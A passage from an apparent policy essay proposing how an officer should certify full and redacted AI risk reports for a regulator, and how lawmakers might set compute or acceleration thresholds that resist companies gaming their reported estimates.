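Certifying only the public text would be a mistake, because every deletion would reduce what the officer answered for. The officer should sign the full report, which would go to the regulator, and separately certify that the public version gives the same central estimate and range and doesn't hide any serious doubts. The public version could also list what the company had removed, as METR did with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Executives could still write a vague full report, but they would have to leave out the required figures, and the regulator would notice. This arrangement would work only if the regulator had enough expert staff to read the reports and enough security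 to keep them secret.

Lawmakers would still need a rule for when extra duties begin. For compute, they could cover any model that exceeds the threshold on either of two estimates. A similar rule for acceleration would cover nearly every developer with noisy data, since a range as wide as 1.1 to 2.9 includes almost any threshold of interest. It would also reward companies for reporting a falsely narrow range. If the rule used the central estimate instead, companies would be tempted to report a figure just below the threshold, such as 1.97. Having an outside evaluator set both the estimate and the range would reduce the temptation, provided that the company couldn't choose which evidence the evaluator saw.
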